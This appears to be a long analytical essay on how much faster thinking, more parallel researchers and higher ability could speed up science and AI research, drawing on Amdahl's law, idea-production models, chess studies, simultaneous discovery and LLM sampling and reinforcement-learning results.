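| Share of time spent thinking (f) | Thought 10 times as fast | Thought 1,000 times as fast | Unlimited speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

If thinking takes up a fraction f of the total time, faster thinking alone can speed up the work by a factor of at most 1/(1 − f). If f is one half, that limit is 2. Making thinking ten times faster already brings most of the possible gain, and going from a thousand to a million times faster adds almost nothing.

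Mathematics has the most to gain from faster thought. Yudkowsky described theoretical mathematics as limited only by how fast its researchers think, which would put f very close to 1. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) examines what would hold science back if reasoning, coding and analysis were abundant, and it also separates out fields whose whole cycle of hypothesis, test and revision can run on a computer. Even in mathematics, f depends on who speeds up, because a lone mathematician who thought a thousand times faster would spend most of their subjective time waiting for referees to review their work.

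Suppose a laboratory biologist's project takes a year, half of it spent on experiments during which the biologist can only wait for things to grow. Infinitely fast thought would save the other six months. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) estimates that very advanced AI could speed up mainly cognitive tasks by at most about 100 times and physical ones by at most about 25. Either speedup alone would make the project slightly less than twice as fast, but both together would make it 40 times as fast. The estimates are upper bounds based on successes in particular, often optimised settings, so 40 is very optimistic.

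Particle physics has less to gain from faster thought. Theorists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964, and physicists found it in 2012 with a collider 27 kilometres around. If the theorists had thought a thousand times faster, they would have published a little sooner but still waited half a century, less any time that faster-thinking engineers could have saved on the design. Astronomers compete for time on expensive telescopes, and Yudkowsky remarks that thinking twice as fast would just make them more frustrated.

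The same formula can describe quite different divisions of labour. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested in 2024 that AI could compress a century of progress in biology into five to ten years. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) accounts for this by assuming that about 90% of scientific labour is routine, which AI can speed up, and that the other 10% is insight, which has to come one step at a time. On that assumption, research could speed up at most tenfold, so the century would take at least ten years. Getting it down to five would require a routine share of 95%. But a mind that thought faster would have its insights faster too, so the limit wouldn't apply to it. Because the 90% is assumed rather than measured, its rough agreement with Amodei's forecast isn't evidence for either.

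### Hours into minutes

A better way to estimate f is to look at someone whose work has sped up. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, the pseudonymous writer dynomight (2026) reported being around 50% more productive at mathematics with AI, even though AI could often do in a few minutes what would have taken hours by hand. If the speed-up on those tasks, S, is very large, 1/(1 − f) must equal about 1.5, so f is about one third. Setting S to 60 gives almost the same result, 34%.

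dynomight explains the modest total by comparing it to a journey from London to Rome. A faster plane helps less than one might expect, because the traveller still has to get to the airport and wait to board. Suppose that the trip takes seven hours from door to door, including two and a half in the air. A plane ten times as fast would cut it to four and three quarter hours, which also happens to be about 1.5 times as fast.

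The estimate of one third is the share of one person's mathematics that AI could take over in late 2026. The rest of the work also involves thinking, such as coming up with ideas for theorems and reorganising an argument to make it clearer, and dynomight found AI still pretty bad at some of it. A mathematician whose whole mind ran sixty times as fast would do all of those things faster, so the f for a uniformly faster mind would be much higher. The estimate is also an impression of productivity, not a timed experiment, and people with a new tool often take on extra tasks that weren't worth doing before.

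The mathematician Aaron Pixton (2026) similarly found that a coding agent could compute a messy example in a fraction of the time it used to take him, but the only benefit was a little saved time. He also thought AI had begun to help him understand mathematics, though not by much.

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed division of work, but people usually change that division once one part becomes much faster. dynomight compares fast proofs to cheap batteries. If batteries cost a hundredth as much, people would find new uses for them and probably rebuild the whole energy system. Similarly, a mathematician who can get a proof in minutes might test fifty conjectures in a week instead of carefully choosing one. dynomight expects that such reorganisation could make mathematics a lot faster even with people still involved, but sees a limit for as long as "doing" mathematics includes understanding it.

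### Whether thought can replace experiments

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence can solve problems just by thinking about them. In a 2008 post on his blog, The Technium, he argued that nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism, and that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new without a collider. Scientists can run a simulation as fast as they like, but checking it against the real thing still takes calendar time. Kelly (2017) made the milder claim that intelligence is only one factor in progress, which he listed as one of five "heresies."

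Kelly's critics accept part of this. *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to a book about the dangers of superintelligence, concedes that a civilisation thinking a thousand times faster wouldn't necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster. Its example is a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. Replacing the horse with a car ten times as fast makes the whole trip only two and a half times as fast. Kelly accepts that AI would speed up science. The two sides disagree about how much experimental work a clever enough thinker could avoid.

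One reply is that old data contain a lot of information that nobody has used. *Think Twice* (2013), a response to Kelly, points out that the ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to build a hot-air balloon, but as far as we know nobody flew one until 1783. This is good evidence against the idea that progress always requires new data, but it is a poor argument for speed, because millions of people in the ancient world had many centuries to think of a balloon and apparently never had the idea.

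The same response describes an experiment in which half of the participants recognised a portrait of Napoleon made of just 42 pixels. They needed very little new information because they already had so much of the right kind. They had all seen pictures of Napoleon before, and human brains are specialised for faces. Thinking faster about the 42 pixels wouldn't have helped anyone who had never heard of him.

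General relativity is a stronger example. According to *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, the theory waited eight years for a test on new data, the solar eclipse of 1919, but careful physicists could already tell from Mercury's orbit that it was right. The eclipse came only three and a half years after the final equations. The eight years are counted from 1911, when Einstein's prediction for the bending of starlight was half the correct value. A German expedition travelled to Crimea to check that prediction during an eclipse in August 1914, but war broke out and the Russians arrested its leader. Photographs of that eclipse might have shown Einstein that his theory was wrong more than a year before he found the right one. So old data can be enough to confirm a theory, but new data might still have saved time in finding this one.

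Yudkowsky raised the possibility that if anyone could work out the shapes of proteins by thought alone, molecular nanotechnology would follow very soon. By 2020 the AI program AlphaFold could predict the shapes of most single proteins well, but the nanotechnology hasn't followed. AlphaFold did extract something new from old data, but only because experimenters had spent decades collecting the roughly 170,000 structures it learned from.

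A second reply is that better thinkers would design better tests. Suppose that one of 1,024 samples contains a rare microbe and that each test takes a week. A biologist could mix half of the samples together, test the mixture, then test half of whichever group contains the microbe, and so on. This takes ten tests and ten weeks. Or the biologist could:

1. number the samples from 0 to 1,023 and write each number in binary, using ten digits
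2. make ten mixtures, the first from every sample whose first digit is 1, the second from every sample whose second digit is 1, and so on
3. test all ten mixtures in the same week
4. write 1 for each mixture that contains the microbe and 0 for each one that doesn't, which spells out the number of the sample.

The second method is ten times as fast with the same number of tests, but it works only if exactly one sample contains the microbe. Its speed comes from a better representation of the problem. If someone could find such a design at all, thinking faster would help them find it sooner.

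Quick tests can mislead when they measure something other than what people care about. In the 1980s doctors gave heart patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, and they could check within days whether the drugs did so. A large trial then found that patients on two of the drugs died more often than those on a placebo. The researchers had to wait for the deaths to learn this, and it isn't clear that any amount of thought about the heartbeat recordings would have revealed it.

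Yudkowsky also argues that researchers, not instruments, must be what limits most laboratories, since most close at night so that their staff can sleep. Where equipment is the bottleneck, as in astronomy, nobody would choose to shut it down. This is a clever argument, but the gain it implies is fairly small, because a laboratory open for 40 of the 168 hours in a week could run its instruments at most 4.2 times as much. It also doesn't show whether the limit is researchers' thinking or their manual work, and some experiments continue overnight anyway, as cells grow and mice age.

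People might then speed up the instruments as well. Yudkowsky notes that nobody has had much reason to build very fast laboratory equipment while slow human brains do the research, and that investment would shift if equipment became the bottleneck. The Human Genome Project gives some support for this. *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* reports that the project took 13 years instead of the planned 15, a modest gain, but that researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years using better methods and equipment. They must therefore have worked at least five times as fast in those two years as in the previous eleven.

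Building better equipment takes calendar time too. A mind running a million times faster than ours would experience a three-day wait for a custom-made protein as more than 8,000 years, so it would have a strong motive to find a faster supplier and plenty of time to work out how.

Kelly is right about the collider, since we can't learn from old data what happens at energies nobody has reached. Many experiments are still slower or less informative than they need to be, as his critics argue. But most of their examples depend on having a better idea about what to test, and a faster mind benefits only if it can come up with that idea.

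### What people do with more time

Nobody can make a person think a thousand times faster, but researchers can change how much time people get. People's scores still differ without a time limit, as they did on Schirner and colleagues' untimed puzzles, so slowness can't be the only reason people fail hard problems. Extra time can make up for some differences between people, but mainly on questions they would get right anyway.

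However, many people don't use the time an untimed test gives them, and hand it in after a few minutes on the hard questions. Finney's proposed test, with unlimited time for Mensa puzzles, would have the same problem unless somebody persuaded the participants to keep working for weeks.

Researchers have records of how well chess players perform with less time to think. In *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, Gobet and Simon (1996) looked at matches in which the world champion Garry Kasparov played national teams of four to eight players simultaneously, so he could give each game only a fraction of his usual attention. With four later-reported matches included, his median performance was 2682 on the Elo scale, which chess organisations use to rate players. His official rating in those years was roughly 2700 to 2800. A player rated 100 points below an opponent should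 still score about 36%, so Kasparov lost some strength, but not a lot. His results varied from match to match, with the middle half spread over about 200 points.

Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst (2003) compared top grandmasters' games at about three minutes a move with rapid games at under thirty seconds a move. They used a chess program to count blunders, meaning moves at least one and a half pawns worse than the program's choice. The players made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves in the slow games and 6.85 in the rapid ones. In blindfold games, played at about the rapid speed but without sight of the board, they made 7.63, which was not reliably different from the rapid figure.

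Chabris and Hearst called the difference between slow and rapid games substantial and took it as evidence that looking ahead matters more than Simon and his colleagues had thought. Gobet drew the opposite conclusion in a reply, *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*. Players with a sixth of the time made only 36.5% more blunders, and Gobet thought the increase would have been larger if skill depended mainly on search.

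That doesn't quite follow. By the earlier search formula, a player who considers all 35 or so legal moves at each turn searches only half a move less deeply when given a sixth of the time. Even a pure searcher might therefore play only slightly worse, so it is hard to tell the two theories apart from the data. But on either theory, a lot of extra time improves play only slightly.

The two blunder rates allow a rough estimate of how small the benefit of extra time is. If each sixfold increase in thinking time reduced blunders by the same proportion, halving them would require more than fifty times as much time, and a thousand times as much would reduce them from about five per 1,000 moves to 1.5. This extrapolates very far from only two data points. Gobet also warns that the program detects only gross mistakes, whereas top players more often lose by accumulating small ones, so more time may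 help in ways that the blunder count doesn't measure.

These experiments mostly gave experts less time to think. It doesn't follow that a beginner given a thousand times longer would play like Kasparov, and de Groot's comparison of Euwe with a strong amateur suggests they wouldn't.

The experiments also can't identify a problem that someone could never solve. In chess, every player can represent every position, so nobody fails because they lack a concept. On a reasoning test, someone who gives up after ten minutes might have succeeded with one more minute, or might never have succeeded. Yudkowsky believes that some people could never solve certain problems, and that some probably can't understand linear algebra at all. In his view, even if they simulated von Neumann by hand, their own brains would still lack the representations that linear algebra needs. This is plausible, but the people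 who failed to learn the subject had only a few terms to learn it, rather than centuries.

Faster thought can't rescue a method that cannot work, but it does give a person more time to read, practise and try a different one. That extra time may not be enough. The chess players practised for more than 25,000 hours without becoming masters, and the graduate student spent 18 hours on the mutilated chessboard without solving it. At a thousand times normal speed, those 18 hours would have felt like two years. The student would have filled about 61,000 pages of notes at the same rate, but we can't know whether any of them would have mentioned the colours of the squares, which the solution depends on.

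## What more minds working in parallel would add

A thousand students could each spend 18 hours on the mutilated chessboard, instead of one student spending two years on it. If each had an independent 1% chance of noticing the colours, about ten of them would solve it, and the chance that nobody did would be about 1 in 23,000. But a thousand copies of the same student might all try the same things, and then the chance that any of them solved it would still be about 1%. Even if ten students did find the proof, only the first would have added anything new.

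### The parallelization exponent

Economists often describe the effect of numbers with a simple formula:

pace of progress ∝ N^λ

where N is the number of researchers and λ is the parallelization exponent. If λ is 1, doubling the researchers doubles the pace. If λ is 0.4, doubling them raises the pace by only 32%, a hundred copies of a researcher make progress about six times as fast as one, and a million copies about 250 times as fast.

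If the researcher thought a hundred times as fast and nothing else held up the work, progress would be a hundred times as fast. With λ at 0.4, it would take 100,000 copies to match that. Someone who buys computers a hundred times as powerful can choose between a hundred times as many minds and the same minds at a hundred times the speed, and would usually do better to choose speed. Numbers have the advantage when the work involves waiting. A hundred laboratories can grow a hundred cell cultures at once, while a fast thinker with one laboratory still has to wait for each culture in turn. (Somebody has to pay for the other 99 laboratories, of course.)

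There are several reasons for λ to be below 1 besides duplicated work. Fred Brooks, who managed a large software project at IBM in the 1960s, pointed out that people who work together have to talk to each other. Ten people make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. Researchers also have to keep up with everyone else's results. In the model of *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (2026), the faster a community advances, the more time its members spend absorbing what the others have found, so each additional member speeds it up less. *Persistence and Uncertainty in the Academic Career* (2012) found that scientists with more coauthors published more, but less than proportionally.

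### How little anyone knows about λ

The obvious way to estimate λ is to compare the number of researchers with the rate of progress over several decades. But ideas may also get harder to find as technology advances, so the usual formula has a second exponent, β:

growth rate of technology = θ × N^λ / A^β

where A is the level of technology and θ is a constant. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, fitted a version of this formula to American data from 1948 to 2014. Research effort and productivity both rose fairly steadily over that period, with a correlation of 0.974, so the data can hardly distinguish a low λ from a high β. By their reckoning, 67 years of data contain about as much information on the separate exponents as three independent observations would. Their best estimate of λ was 1.33, with a standard error of 0.82. That isn't significantly different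 from zero, which would mean that extra researchers make no difference at all.

Erdil and colleagues got a much tighter estimate for the chess program Stockfish, 0.39 with a standard error of 0.08. However, they measured effort by the number of tests the project ran each day, not by the number of people thinking about chess programs. Promising periods may also have attracted more testing, which would distort the estimate. For four other kinds of software, the central estimates were between 1.3 and 2.1, but the ranges were very wide, such as 0.4 to 11 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

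Other figures for λ have a weaker basis than their precision suggests. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.75, a value assumed by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, although their main estimate for the American economy assumes 1. A meta-analysis that Erdil and colleagues cite found an average of about 0.2. A commenter on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* complained that the paper under discussion did not justify its estimate of diminishing returns to parallel labour, and worried that readers would mistake formality for evidence.

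| λ | Pace with 100 copies | Pace with a million copies | Copies needed to match a hundredfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.5 times | 16 times | 10 billion |
| 0.4 | 6.3 | 250 | 100,000 |
| 0.75 | 32 | 32,000 | 460 |
| 1 | 100 | 1,000,000 | 100 |

The formula itself might be wrong. Yudkowsky describes, without endorsing it, a scenario in which millions of von Neumanns accomplish only logarithmically more than one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also considers a formula in which the pace depends on the logarithm of the number of researchers. Going from 4,000 to 4 million researchers would then raise the pace by a factor of 1.8, compared with 16 under the earlier formula if λ were 0.4.

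Historical data may also be a poor guide to what copies would add. As research has expanded, it has probably drawn in less able people, which lowers λ in those data. Copies of one excellent researcher wouldn't have that problem, but they would be much more alike than human scientists are.

### A ceiling on parallel work

Phil Trammell, an economist at the research organisation Epoch AI, finds it implausible that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast, as any formula of the form N^λ implies. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, make them and test them, probably several times over. If the job normally takes a year, the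 formula with λ at 0.4 implies that about 630 billion times as many engineers could do it in ten minutes.

Trammell therefore proposes a ceiling on how much research effort counts, set by "parallelization technology", the tools for dividing up research, coordinating it and combining the results. Trammell's example is software that lets teams of AI agents work together. Effort beyond what these tools can use at once adds nothing. If λ is 0.4 and the tools can use 10,000 copies, then 10,000 copies would multiply the pace by about 40, and a million copies would raise it no further.

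The ceiling isn't fixed, since research can improve the tools too. It matters most if AI does all AI research, because better algorithms then let the same computers run more AI researchers, who find still better algorithms. Trammell distinguishes three cases:

1. The tools improve at least as fast as the supply of researchers grows. The ceiling never matters, and an explosion happens if the standard models predict one.
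2. The tools improve faster than technology in general but more slowly than the supply of researchers. Progress still explodes, but it takes longer.
3. The tools improve just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth. Automation may raise the growth rate, but growth doesn't keep accelerating.

Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably lead to an explosion, and that a shortage of researchers has usually mattered more than a shortage of tools. AI researchers should also be easier to coordinate than people, because new ones can start with everything the others know. That would greatly raise the limit on what parallel research can add, though perhaps as a one-time gain.

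The feedback loop may not be strong enough yet for the ceiling to matter. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that the loop would sustain itself if each one-point gain on an index of AI capabilities raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that the actual increase has been 9% since coding agents appeared, though it has been rising. They also don't assume that exponents like λ stay constant, since a shortage of people, data or computing power could lower the returns as AI improves.

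Nobody has measured how many AI agents can usefully work on one problem at the same time. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. At some group size, extra agents would mostly repeat each other's work. Researchers could then improve the coordination tools and measure how much that size changes. Every group needs the same amount of time because later improvements are harder to find than early ones, and a long experiment would make it hard to separate that effect from the effect of duplicated work.

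This seems well worth doing, but the result might overstate how much working in parallel would help other research. An agent working on NanoGPT can quickly find out whether a change helped, so a group can easily combine its members' successes. Two half-finished theories of gravity are much harder to combine.

### A hundred Einsteins

Trammell also suggests that quantum mechanics might have developed more slowly with a hundred Einsteins working on it than with one Einstein and one Bohr. Einstein helped found quantum theory in 1905 with his work on light, but he never accepted that chance is fundamental to physics. Niels Bohr did, and the two argued about it for decades. Einstein's objections made Bohr clarify his position, and in 1935 they led Einstein and two colleagues to describe what physicists now call entanglement. A hundred Einsteins would presumably have shared his objection, though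 this can't be tested, and one of them might have changed his mind.

Shared biases reduce the benefit of making more attempts. In the earlier model of luck, the best of 10,000 attempts is typically about 45 times as good as a middling one, but that figure assumes that the attempts are independent. Copies that share a blind spot tend to fail together. If 90% of the variation in (log) results is common to all the copies and only 10% differs between them, the best of 10,000 attempts is typically only 3.3 times as good as a middling one, which is about what six independent researchers would achieve.

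Current AI models seem to share blind spots, since the extra research proposals that Zhong and colleagues collected mostly repeated the same kinds. Trammell calls this lack of diversity a severe limitation today but expects it to be temporary, because developers can alter an artificial network far more easily than a brain. In time they might make a team of AIs more varied than any human team, but that would take deliberate work, and the AIs would no longer be copies in the usual sense.

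### Three imaginary companies

Real AI researchers would probably differ from human ones in number, speed and quality all at once. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland (2025) imagined three AI companies whose researchers differ in all three ways. Each company has the same total computing, equal to 10 million of Nvidia's H100 chips running for a year.

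| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality | all like the median at a leading AI company | like a leading AI company after rapid hiring | all like the world's 100 best |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers think fifty times as fast as people. Greenblatt and Lifland argue that anyone who expects SlowCorp to get much less done than NormalCorp should also expect AutomatedCorp to get much more done. They guess that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's week. AutomatedCorp should then progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and their best guess is twenty times.

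The step up has fifty times as many researchers and the step down only a fifth as many, because Greenblatt and Lifland wanted to allow for diminishing returns. A fivefold increase with λ at 0.7 and a fiftyfold increase with λ at 0.3 both raise the pace about threefold. So by their figures, the extra people speed up the work about threefold and the extra time speeds it up by up to fifty times. Together these would give a speedup of about 160 before counting quality, so a guess of twenty implies that the company loses most of the benefit because its supply of computing is fixed.

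They also assume that running a researcher fifty times as fast takes fifty times as many chips, so the same chips could run 10 million researchers at ordinary speed, or 2,500 times NormalCorp's staff. With λ at 0.3, that would give a factor of about ten instead of 160.

The strongest objection in the comments was that SlowCorp is slow partly because it has less labour and partly because its methods suit companies with far more labour per chip. A SlowCorp that had always had 625,000 chips per researcher would have developed different methods, such as automating its experiments much earlier, and would get more done. Because some of SlowCorp's slowness comes from unsuitable methods, the comparison exaggerates how much AutomatedCorp would gain from more labour, though the commenter who raised this found it very hard to say by how much.

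Another commenter thought that what limits AI research is the number of experiments on nearly full-sized models, since ideas that work on small models often fail on large ones. Greenblatt replied that some discoveries made on small models clearly do carry over. A third expected a thousand groups of AI researchers to have the same twenty insights fifty times each, and preferred a factor of ten to twenty. Greenblatt answered that even with λ at 0.4, which was about the harshest value he had heard of, fifty times as many workers would be worth a fivefold speed-up, and that these workers would be faster and better as well. (The meta-analysis average of 0.2 is harsher, and makes them worth only a factor of 2.2.)

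The two most important numbers, ten and twenty, are still guesses. The exercise is useful mainly for finding inconsistencies in people's views. Someone who thinks SlowCorp would do nearly as well as NormalCorp can consistently expect little from automation.

### Converting ability into numbers

Quality is the hardest of the three to put into a formula. Tom Davidson, who models how AI might speed up AI research, handles it by converting a gain in ability into an equivalent number of researchers:

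1. Find out how much faster research goes when the researchers are slightly more able.
2. Work out how many more researchers of the original ability would give the same increase.
3. Assume that every further gain of the same size multiplies the pace by the same amount.

In Davidson's illustration, raising ability by one standard deviation has the same effect as tripling the number of researchers. Either change makes progress 1.5 times as fast, which implies a λ of 0.37. A scientist who could make progress ten times as fast would then be 5.7 standard deviations above average, or about one person in 150 million if ability follows a bell curve. That scientist would be equivalent to about 500 average ones.

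Davidson equates a genius with 500 average scientists only as a way of measuring, and says that perhaps no number of them could replace one. The measure gives a sensible answer as long as the third step holds, so that greater ability keeps adding to output at the same rate. The method also assumes that the returns to extra researchers never run out, which is plainly false for real copies. Davidson hopes that the two unrealistic assumptions roughly cancel.

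The third step has some support within the human range, since Olympiad scores continued to predict success all the way up to the Fields Medal. There are no data beyond that range. A critic of Davidson's method suggested that a hypothetical person who had read and understood the entire internet would approach every problem from a new direction, and might easily make many discoveries that no group of human-level researchers would ever make. Davidson thought this was a good reason to expect larger returns above the human range than within it, and proposed comparing the best researcher with the tenth best to see whether returns grow towards the top.

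His estimates are uncertain even for small gains. His main parameters implied that AIs trained with ten times as much effective computing would do research four times as fast, but a second calculation, based partly on a survey of lab employees, gave 2.2 times as fast. A reader also had to correct an input to the second calculation.

### Simultaneous discoveries

In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton used historical evidence to make a similar conversion between one genius and many other scientists. Many discoveries have more than one discoverer. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both invented calculus, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both proposed natural selection. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such cases and asked whether inventions are inevitable. Merton thought that simultaneous discovery was the normal pattern and that most lone discoverers had made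 their discovery before anyone else could. On this view, a genius makes many discoveries that other people would have made one at a time.

Merton's example was the physicist Lord Kelvin. Merton and Elinor Barber went through some 400 of Kelvin's papers and addresses and found 32 discoveries that Kelvin later learned someone else had also made. Those discoveries involved thirty other scientists, so replacing Kelvin for them would have taken about thirty people.

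But several of the thirty, such as Hermann von Helmholtz and Henri Poincaré, were among the greatest scientists of the century. Kelvin's record is good evidence that great scientists can often replace one another, but much weaker evidence that many ordinary ones can replace any of them. It is also hard to test whether someone else would have made a lone discovery if its discoverer had not published.

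Simultaneous discoveries would happen by chance even if no discovery were inevitable. Derek de Solla Price compared scientists to a thousand blindfolded people who each reach for one of a thousand apples. On average, 368 apples get no hand, 368 get one, 184 get two and 80 get three or more. This roughly fits the proportions of double, triple and larger coincidences in Merton's records. Price's model also implies that scientists miss more than a third of the discoveries within reach.

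Price's apples also show how λ can fall as numbers grow. A hundred pickers get about 95 different apples, a thousand get 632, and ten thousand get nearly all 1,000. The first tenfold increase in pickers brings almost seven times as many apples, and the second only 58% more. After that, further pickers add almost nothing until new apples grow. In science, new discoveries often become possible only after earlier ones have been made, so progress also depends on serial depth.

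### The Ortega hypothesis

The philosopher José Ortega y Gasset wrote in 1930 that experimental science had advanced largely through the work of mediocre people. If he was right, adding more scientists should be enough to speed up progress, even if none of them are exceptional. In 1972 the sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole tested the idea by looking at which work physicists cited. They found that physicists, including the less distinguished ones, mostly cited papers by a small, eminent minority. The Coles concluded that most physicists contribute little to later discoveries, and suggested that science might progress just as fast with fewer of them.

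Citations are a flawed measure because they leave out much of the routine work that Ortega had in mind. Physicists seldom cite the people who calibrated their instruments or taught them, and the Matthew effect draws citations towards famous names. Cutting the number of physicists also has a practical problem, because nobody can tell in advance who will end up in the eminent minority. If one young physicist in a hundred will do important work and the selectors are guessing, halving the intake would also halve the important work.

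### After a leading scientist dies

Premature deaths come closer to an experiment, because each death removes one scientist and leaves the others in place. Pierre Azoulay and two colleagues reported in 2010 that when a leading life scientist died unexpectedly, the scientist's collaborators published 5% to 8% less from then on, after adjusting for quality. A 2019 study by Azoulay and two co-authors examined the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who had died while still active. Their collaborators published far fewer papers in those fields afterwards, but everybody else published about 8% more on average, which made up for the loss within a few years. The new papers were unusually likely to be highly cited, and many came from people new to the field.

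So progress continued in these fields after their stars died, and the newcomers may even have been waiting for a chance. This is decent evidence that stars are replaceable, but only in established fields, where the star may already have made their main discovery. It doesn't show what would have happened if that person had died at twenty. The replacements were also outsiders with different ideas, and copies of the star would not have been outsiders.

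### Teams and crowds

Extra researchers can join large teams or form many small ones. In 2019 Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans compared the two using more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects. They measured how disruptive each paper was from the later papers that cited it or its references:

disruption = (papers citing it alone − papers citing both it and its references) / all the later papers

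"All the later papers" includes those that cite only the references. If seven papers cite just the new paper, two cite it along with its references and one cites only the references, the score is (7 − 2)/10, or 0.5. Small teams tended to score higher, while large teams tended to develop existing ideas, and the pattern held even when the same person worked in teams of different sizes. The formula may explain some of the gap, because large teams tend to list more references, and a longer list makes later papers more likely to cite one of them, which lowers the score. If the pattern is real, a million copies might do better as several hundred thousand small teams than as one large project, though many of those teams would repeat each other's work.

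Garry Kasparov's 1999 chess game against the world is a rare case of a crowd facing one exceptional person. Over four months, more than 50,000 people from some 75 countries voted on each move on a Microsoft website. If they had voted without talking to one another, they would presumably have played like a decent amateur. But four young experts recommended moves, and one of them, the 15-year-old Irina Krush, collected the best analysis from an online forum and organised it into a single tree of variations. The crowd usually followed her advice, and reached a complicated endgame that Kasparov found extremely difficult. Late in the game the voters rejected a move that Krush preferred, and Kasparov won after 62 moves.

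In Trammell's terms, the forum and Krush's tree were parallelization technology, and they seem to have mattered more than the number of voters. The effect of the crowd's size is harder to judge because the forum's contributors included grandmasters and people with chess programs, and a few dozen of them may have done most of the useful work. Unlike Kasparov, the crowd also had to discuss its plans in public, and he later admitted that he had been reading them.

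## What AI systems have reproduced so far

A language model can use extra computation in two ways. It can write a longer chain of reasoning before it answers, with each step building on earlier ones. This adds serial depth, much as extra time does for a person. The model can also attempt the same problem many times from scratch, which is the closest equivalent to having copies of a person work on it. Researchers can run the same model both ways on the same problems and compare how many it solves, which they can't do with a human scientist.

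### Longer reasoning and repeated attempts

If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

| Chance per attempt (p) | 1 attempt | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 1 million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
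| 0.000001 | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 63% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, a thousand independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success. If each has no chance, all of them will fail. But a thousand failures don't show that the chance is zero, since it could still be as high as 0.3% per attempt.

Somebody also has to recognise the right answer. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Bradley Brown and colleagues (2024) tested a small model on competition mathematics problems. With 100 attempts per problem, the model produced at least one right answer for 82.9% of the problems, and with 10,000 attempts it did so for 98.4%. But when the researchers picked a single answer, by majority vote or with a second model that scored the answers, the extra attempts raised accuracy only from 40.5% to 41.4%. Majority voting fails whenever one wrong answer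 is more common than the right one, and adding votes makes that error more certain.

In mathematics, a program can recognise whether a proof is correct. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs in a form that a computer can check line by line, so a model can produce a thousand bad proofs and waste only computing time.

Whether longer reasoning beats repeated attempts depends on the problem. Mirtaheri and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Think!*, studied puzzles about whether a path connects two points in a network. The solver has to follow the path link by link, and for some networks one long chain of reasoning does as much as exponentially many short ones. Ghosal and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More Always Help?*, made models keep reasoning after they had reached an answer. Accuracy rose at first and then fell, and using the same computation for several separate attempts and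 a vote worked better. These results are compatible because separate attempts are useless if none is long enough to reach the end of the path, while a model that has already gone wrong may only make more mistakes by continuing. A model also has to be good enough to use the extra time, as the experiments on research taste showed.

### Whether training adds abilities

Models learned to use long reasoning largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems with checkable answers, and training makes whatever led to correct answers more likely. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue and colleagues (2025) asked whether this gives a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at what it could already do.

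Suppose a test has ten problems. Before training, a model solves each of nine problems 10% of the time and never solves the tenth. After training, it solves each of six problems 80% of the time and never solves the other four. With one attempt at each problem, the trained model averages 48% and the original averages 9%. With a hundred attempts at each, the trained model solves six problems and the original almost certainly solves nine.

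Yue and colleagues found this sort of pattern in several families of models, in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems than the untrained "base" models when given few attempts, but fewer when given many. The base models already produced the trained models' solutions occasionally. Distillation, in which a model learns from the answers of a stronger one, did add new patterns of reasoning.

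With enough attempts, however, a model can reach the right answer by luck. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a popular test for models, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A random guess is therefore right with probability p = 0.001, and a thousand guesses per question would include the right answer for about 63% of questions. Yue and colleagues read some of the base models' answers to questions they rarely got right, and found at least one sound solution for most of those questions. But Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) reported that trained models kept their lead at large k when the reasoning had to be right as well as the answer.

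Other replies changed how the model was trained. In *ProRL*, Mingjie Liu and colleagues (2025) continued reinforcement learning for much longer than usual, and their model then solved some kinds of problems that the base model had failed at every attempt. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum can also enable a model to solve problems its base model can't. This is plausible because reinforcement learning has nothing to reinforce on a problem the model never solves, and practice on easier problems may raise its chance of solving a harder one above zero.

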